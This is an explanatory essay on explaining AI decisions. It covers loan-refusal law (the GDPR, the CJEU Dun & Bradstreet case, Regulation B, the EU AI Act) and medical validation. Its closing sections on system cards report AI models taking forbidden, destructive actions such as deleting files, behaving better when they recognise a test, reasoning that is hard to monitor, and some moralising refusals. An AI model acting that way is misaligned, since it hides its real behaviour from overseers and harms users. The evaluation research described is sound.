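Verification is also limited when the correct answer depends on the future. Fok and Weld imagine two identical loan applications for which the AI gives the same advice, but one borrower repays and the other doesn't. No explanation available at the time could show in which case the advice was right. They argue that it is better to judge reliance by whether the person followed whichever was *expected* to be more accurate, the AI or their own judgment. To make that choice, a loan officer needs to know how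 often both they and the model make mistakes on similar applications.

An explanation can show that a decision is unacceptable even when the prediction behind it is accurate. Chan (2026), in *Preference for Explainable AI*, asked participants to act as lenders using an AI's predictions of who would default. When explanations revealed that the AI penalised women or borrowers who weren't white, participants were more likely to override the most profitable recommendation. But when their own bonuses depended on repayment, they asked for the predictions and avoided the explanations. They avoided explanations less when these seemed purely financial or omitted the borrowers' demographic details, which suggests that they preferred not to know about the discrimination. A lender that rewards its officers for repaid loans could therefore find that few of them choose to read explanations, even accurate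 ones.

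## What laws and release decisions require

Loan applicants can sometimes demand an explanation, even if the lender's own officers would rather not read one. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since 2018, covers decisions that a computer makes about a person without human involvement, if they have legal or similarly significant effects. Its preamble cites the automatic refusal of an online credit application as an example. The organisation responsible for processing the person's data, called the *controller*, must provide "meaningful information about the logic involved". Lawyers disagreed for years about how much this phrase required.

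### The refused phone contract

The EU's Court of Justice (CJEU) gave much of the answer in February 2025, in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*. A mobile phone operator had refused a customer, CK, a contract costing €10 a month because an automated assessment by the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet found her not creditworthy. The agency told her that it had given certain socio-demographic data "equal weighting". The information she received, including a score, suggested that her credit was very good, so it can't have accurately explained why the operator refused her.

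An Austrian court asked an expert what the agency should disclose. The expert's list included the personal data the agency had used, the mathematical formula, the value it had given CK on each factor, and the ranges within which different data got the same value. The expert also wanted CK to be able to check this information against a list of scores that the agency had calculated by the same rule in the six months before and after hers.

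The CJEU decided that CK had a right to an explanation of "the procedure and principles actually applied" to her data. Neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step would satisfy this, because neither is concise and intelligible. The complexity of a system doesn't excuse the controller from explaining it. The court suggested that it could be enough to tell a person how far different personal data would have changed the result.

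The word "actually" means that the explanation must be faithful. The court's suggestion is an explanation by counterfactual input, but several such explanations can be true at once. Suppose the lender's model would have approved the translator if her income had been 6,000 higher, or if her recorded employment had been at least 24 months instead of zero. Both explanations are faithful, but only the second would lead her to the empty box on the form. The judgment doesn't specify which one a controller should choose. The translator might still discover the fault, because the GDPR separately entitles her to see the personal data that the lender used and check that it is correct.

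According to the CJEU's press release, the explanation must enable the person to understand and challenge the decision. The court reasoned that people can't properly contest a decision without knowing the reasons for it. The controller can meet this purpose without disclosing how often its system is wrong.

The agency had also argued that the details were a trade secret. The court ruled that a controller who wants to withhold trade secrets or other people's data must give that information to a supervisory authority or a court, which then decides how much the person requesting access may see. A judge could therefore examine other people's scores even if CK could not. Access to those scores matters for finding failures because they were the only item on the expert's list that concerned more than one output.

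### Reasons for refusing credit in the United States

Since the 1970s, US law has required lenders to give reasons for refusing credit. The Equal Credit Opportunity Act and its implementing rule, Regulation B, apply whether a person or a model made the decision. A creditor normally has 30 days from receiving a completed application to notify the applicant. It must either state its reasons or tell the applicant how to request them. The reasons must be specific and must be the principal ones, so a creditor can't simply write that the applicant's score was too low.

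The official commentary on Regulation B advises that listing more than four reasons is unlikely to be helpful. It also allows creditors to name a factor without explaining how or why it counted against the applicant. The translator's notice could therefore list "length of employment" without mentioning the zero. But the lender can't leave out a principal reason just because it looks strange. If the model relied mainly on the age of an applicant's car, the notice would have to say so.

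The commentary describes two acceptable ways for a creditor that uses a scoring system to choose its reasons. The creditor can compare the applicant's points on each factor with the average for all applicants, or with the average for those who scored at or just above the pass mark. As with SHAP, the choice of baseline can change the explanation. Suppose the translator's points were as follows.

| Factor | Translator | Average of all applicants | Average of those who just passed |
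| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Income | 20 | 35 | 30 |
| Length of employment | 10 | 22 | 24 |

Compared with all applicants, she is 15 points behind on income and 12 on length of employment, so income comes first. Compared with those who just passed, she is 10 behind on income and 14 on length of employment, so length of employment comes first. In a model with dozens of factors, the choice of method could determine which four of them she reads about.

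### Decisions that a person makes with AI

The GDPR right doesn't cover every loan that involves a model. If an officer makes the final decision and gives real weight to other considerations, the decision isn't solely automated. (A score can itself count as the automated decision if a lender draws strongly on it, as the CJEU ruled in a 2023 case about the German credit agency SCHUFA.)

The EU's AI Act fills part of this gap. It distinguishes a system's *provider*, who develops it or puts it on the market, from its *deployer*, who uses it. Under the European Commission's text of Article 86, people can demand an explanation from a deployer that made a decision about them based on a high-risk system's output. The decision must significantly affect them in a way they consider harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. This right covers most of the uses listed in Annex III of the Act,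 including credit scoring.

| Rule | Who must explain | Decisions covered | What the person can learn |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GDPR | The controller | Solely automated, with significant effects | The procedure and principles actually applied to their data |
| Regulation B | The creditor | Refusals of credit, with or without AI | The specific principal reasons |
| AI Act, Article 86 | The deployer | Based on a listed high-risk system's output, with significant effects | The AI's role and the main elements of the decision |

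Article 86 concerns the deployer's decision, which may have little to do with the model's reasons. An officer might tell the translator that the model recommended a refusal and that the officer agreed because her income was low. This could cover the AI's role and the main elements of the decision without explaining why the model recommended a refusal. BEUC, a European consumer organisation that had campaigned for the right to an explanation, argues in *Consumers right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026) that the explanation has to be good enough for people to challenge the decision effectively.

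The article applies only where no other EU law provides the same right. According to an opinion piece published by AlgoSoc, the article's practical effect is likely to be limited because it is secondary to the GDPR and covers only high-risk systems.

### Duties to find and disclose failures

Other parts of the AI Act require knowledge of a system's failures, mostly from providers. If a software company had built the lender's model, it would be the provider and the lender would be the deployer.

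Article 9 requires providers to manage risks for as long as the system is in use. This includes identifying known and reasonably foreseeable risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, and reviewing data collected after release. Providers must also test the system before it goes on the market, using metrics and "probabilistic thresholds" defined in advance. The Act doesn't set values for these thresholds. A provider that chose a maximum error rate of 5% for all applicants could pass its own test with the model that gets 40% of self-employed applicants wrong, although it would still have to judge the remaining risks acceptable.

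Article 13 requires the provider to give the deployer instructions for use that state the system's expected accuracy and any known and foreseeable circumstances that may affect it. The instructions must also describe foreseeable circumstances that could endanger health, safety or fundamental rights. The provider has to report performance for specific groups only "when appropriate", so it might omit the self-employed. But if the provider knew that empty boxes caused errors, it should tell the lender, because this would be a known circumstance affecting accuracy.

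Article 13 sets weaker requirements for explaining single outputs. Deployers must be able to interpret the outputs and use them appropriately, but the instructions need to describe the system's ability to explain its outputs only "where applicable". A provider could perhaps comply by supplying a good guide to what the scores mean, without any feature attributions.

Article 14 covers human oversight of the system while it is in use. The provider must supply the system so that overseers can understand its relevant capacities and limitations, notice anomalies, interpret its output correctly, override or stop it, and stay aware of their own tendency to rely on it too much. Overseers therefore need to understand both the system's limitations and its individual outputs, although the requirement about limitations is more specific.

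It is hard to tell when a provider has done enough. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) raises the problem of defining clear standards for effective oversight. It notes that Argentina, Bahrain, Uganda and South Africa already enforce similar but vaguer requirements for human involvement. A provider could give loan officers a list of weak slices and claim that the officers understand the system's limitations, but in the trial with fake hotel reviews, people who read such descriptions were no more accurate on the slices described. A test of whether officers catch the model's errors would be better evidence than a record that they received the list.

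### What applies in December 2026

Articles 9, 13 and 14 don't apply yet. They were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but in July 2026 the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them. Its stated reasons include delays in preparing technical standards and in setting up national authorities.

| Provision | Start date |
| --- | --- |
| GDPR right to meaningful information | Already applies |
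| AI Act, Articles 9, 13 and 14, for uses listed in Annex III, such as credit scoring | 2 December 2027 |
| The same articles for AI in products listed in Annex I, such as medical devices | 2 August 2028 |
| AI Act, Article 86 | Formally 2 August 2026 |

The European Union exempts high-risk systems from these duties if they are on the market or in service before the relevant date, unless their design changes significantly afterwards. A private lender that installs its model in November 2027 and never redesigns it might never receive the information that Article 13 requires. For systems intended for public authorities, the exemption ends on 2 August 2030.

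It is less clear when Article 86 starts to apply. The Omnibus didn't postpone its chapter, and artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 86*, part of an online guide to the Act, gives the start date as 2 August 2026. But the rules for classifying high-risk systems don't apply until December 2027. A lender could argue that it has no high-risk system until then, while an applicant could reply that credit scoring is already listed in Annex III. The exemption for existing systems supports the lender, because it covers deployers and refers to the whole Act. Until a court decides, an applicant would be safer relying on the GDPR where it applies.

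Article 4, which is already in force, requires providers and deployers to support the "AI literacy" of people who operate their systems. The Omnibus weakened this duty by adding that nobody has to guarantee any particular level of literacy.

The Omnibus also added a duty for providers whose AI systems other companies turn into high-risk ones, for example by adapting a general chatbot to assess loans. The original provider must tell the other company about the system's "known limitations and failure modes", unless it has clearly specified that nobody may change the system into a high-risk one. This duty is in the postponed part of the Act, so it will not apply until December 2027 at the earliest.

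### Validation or explanation in medicine

The law requires both kinds of knowledge, but some researchers think regulators should care much more about where models fail than about explanations of individual outputs. Ghassemi, Oakden-Rayner and Beam argued in *The false hope of current approaches to explainable artificial intelligence in health care* (2021) that current methods can't reliably explain a decision about an individual patient. A heat map may show which part of a chest X-ray led a model to diagnose pneumonia, but that area contains many features. The doctor can't tell whether the model responded to a cloudy patch of lung or to the outline of the heart, and may assume that it used whatever a doctor would have looked for.

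They recommended rigorous validation instead, which means testing a model on many patients, including some from hospitals that didn't supply its training data. Doctors already prescribe some drugs whose mechanisms nobody fully understands, because trials have shown that they work. The three authors accepted that explanations could help developers and auditors examine a system as a whole.

Validation can establish how often a model is wrong, and for whom. The main objection is that if a model rules out a disease and the patient thinks this is a mistake, an accuracy of 95% gives them no specific grounds to contest it. The CJEU's argument about CK applies here too, since a right to challenge a decision is of little use to someone who doesn't know what the decision was based on.

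In *The four dimensions of contestable AI diagnostics* (2020), Ploug and Holm start from the patient's right to contest a diagnosis and ask what information would make that possible. They identify four kinds: the data the system uses, its possible biases, its performance, and how the work is divided between the system and the doctors. Information about biases and performance is knowledge about failures, which validation is well suited to provide.

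This makes the disagreement smaller than it first appears. A patient with an unusual condition could contest a diagnosis effectively without a heat map, by showing that the model had performed badly on similar patients or had used an outdated test result. But the patient would have to know which data the model used, and a validation study of other patients could not provide that information.

### The evidence in system cards

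Developers of the largest language models publish *system cards*, which report how they tested a model and what they concluded before releasing it. The cards show what evidence a company considers when it judges a whole model. The table gives conclusions from four cards Anthropic published in 2026 for Claude Mythos 5, Claude Sonnet 5, Claude Opus 5, and Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1.

| Conclusion | Evidence |
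| --- | --- |
| Mythos 5 is about as well aligned as Opus 4.8 and slightly behind Mythos Preview | Tests of behaviour |
| Opus 5 is Anthropic's most aligned model to date | An automated audit of behaviour |
| Sonnet 5 remarks that it may be in a test much more often than earlier models did | The text that the model writes |
| Mythos 5 is aware that some of its reckless or destructive actions are transgressive | Analysis of the model's internals |
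| The risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment is low, instead of very low as before (Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1) | Recent incidents in cybersecurity evaluations |

The overall judgments about alignment are based on behaviour. They are mostly rankings, so they don't show how often a model will misbehave in use, and averages can hide rare but serious cases, as they did in Anthropic's blind audit. Anthropic also reports some more specific results. Sonnet 5 hallucinates and flatters less than Sonnet 4.6, but it is slightly more often too discouraging or moralising and a little more susceptible to harmful system prompts. A company choosing between the two models could use these results much as a loan officer would use a description of a weak slice.

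The internal evidence about Mythos 5 helps explain a failure that Anthropic had already observed in its behaviour, and could affect the choice of fix. Clearer instructions might help if a model deletes files because it doesn't recognise that this is forbidden, but probably wouldn't if it recognises this and deletes them anyway.

The last row is the only one in which Anthropic raised its estimate of a risk. It attributes the change to greater uncertainty after the few incidents, not to a measured failure rate.

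### Models that recognise tests

A behavioural test can understate misbehaviour if the model behaves better when it recognises the test. Suppose a model misbehaves in 10 of 1,000 test conversations, or 1%. It recognises 800 of the conversations as tests and misbehaves in 2 of those and in 8 of the other 200, or 4%. If real users' requests rarely look like tests, the rate in use could be closer to 4%.

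These figures wouldn't prove that recognising the test improved the model's behaviour, because the 200 conversations might also have offered more temptation. Researchers can check this by steering the model away from its representation of being in a test and running the same conversations again. Since steering can damage a model, they need to compare the results with those from steering in random directions.

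Anthropic used steering in this way before releasing Claude Sonnet 4.5 in September 2025. The *Claude Sonnet 4.5 System Card* reports this work alongside automated audits, outside testing by the UK AI Security Institute and Apollo Research, and evidence from early use. When Anthropic suppressed the model's representations of being tested, some of the interventions made it misbehave more often. This suggested that its good behaviour in the audits depended partly on recognising that it was being tested.

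Anthropic continued this work in 2026. According to Yalvaçer's *An In-Depth Analysis of the Claude Mythos System Card*, Anthropic searched the model's activations for unspoken awareness of being tested, then suppressed that awareness to see whether behaviour changed. This internal evidence helps show how far the behavioural results will hold outside the tests. It doesn't replace behavioural testing, because the researchers still have to count misbehaviour in the conversations where they suppressed the awareness.

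Reading the model's reasoning would be a simpler way to detect test awareness, but it would miss some cases, since Anthropic found that Mythos 5 doesn't always mention it. The increase for Sonnet 5 is therefore ambiguous. If mentions of being tested rose from 10% to 20% of conversations, the model might be recognising twice as many tests, or recognising the same number and mentioning them twice as often.

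Anthropic would need to know how faithful the reasoning is to tell these apart from the text alone. It had no viable dedicated evaluations of faithfulness when it released Sonnet 4.5. None of the 2026 conclusions in the table depends on such a measurement. OpenAI likewise released GPT-6 Astra even though the model's reasoning was harder to monitor than its predecessor's.
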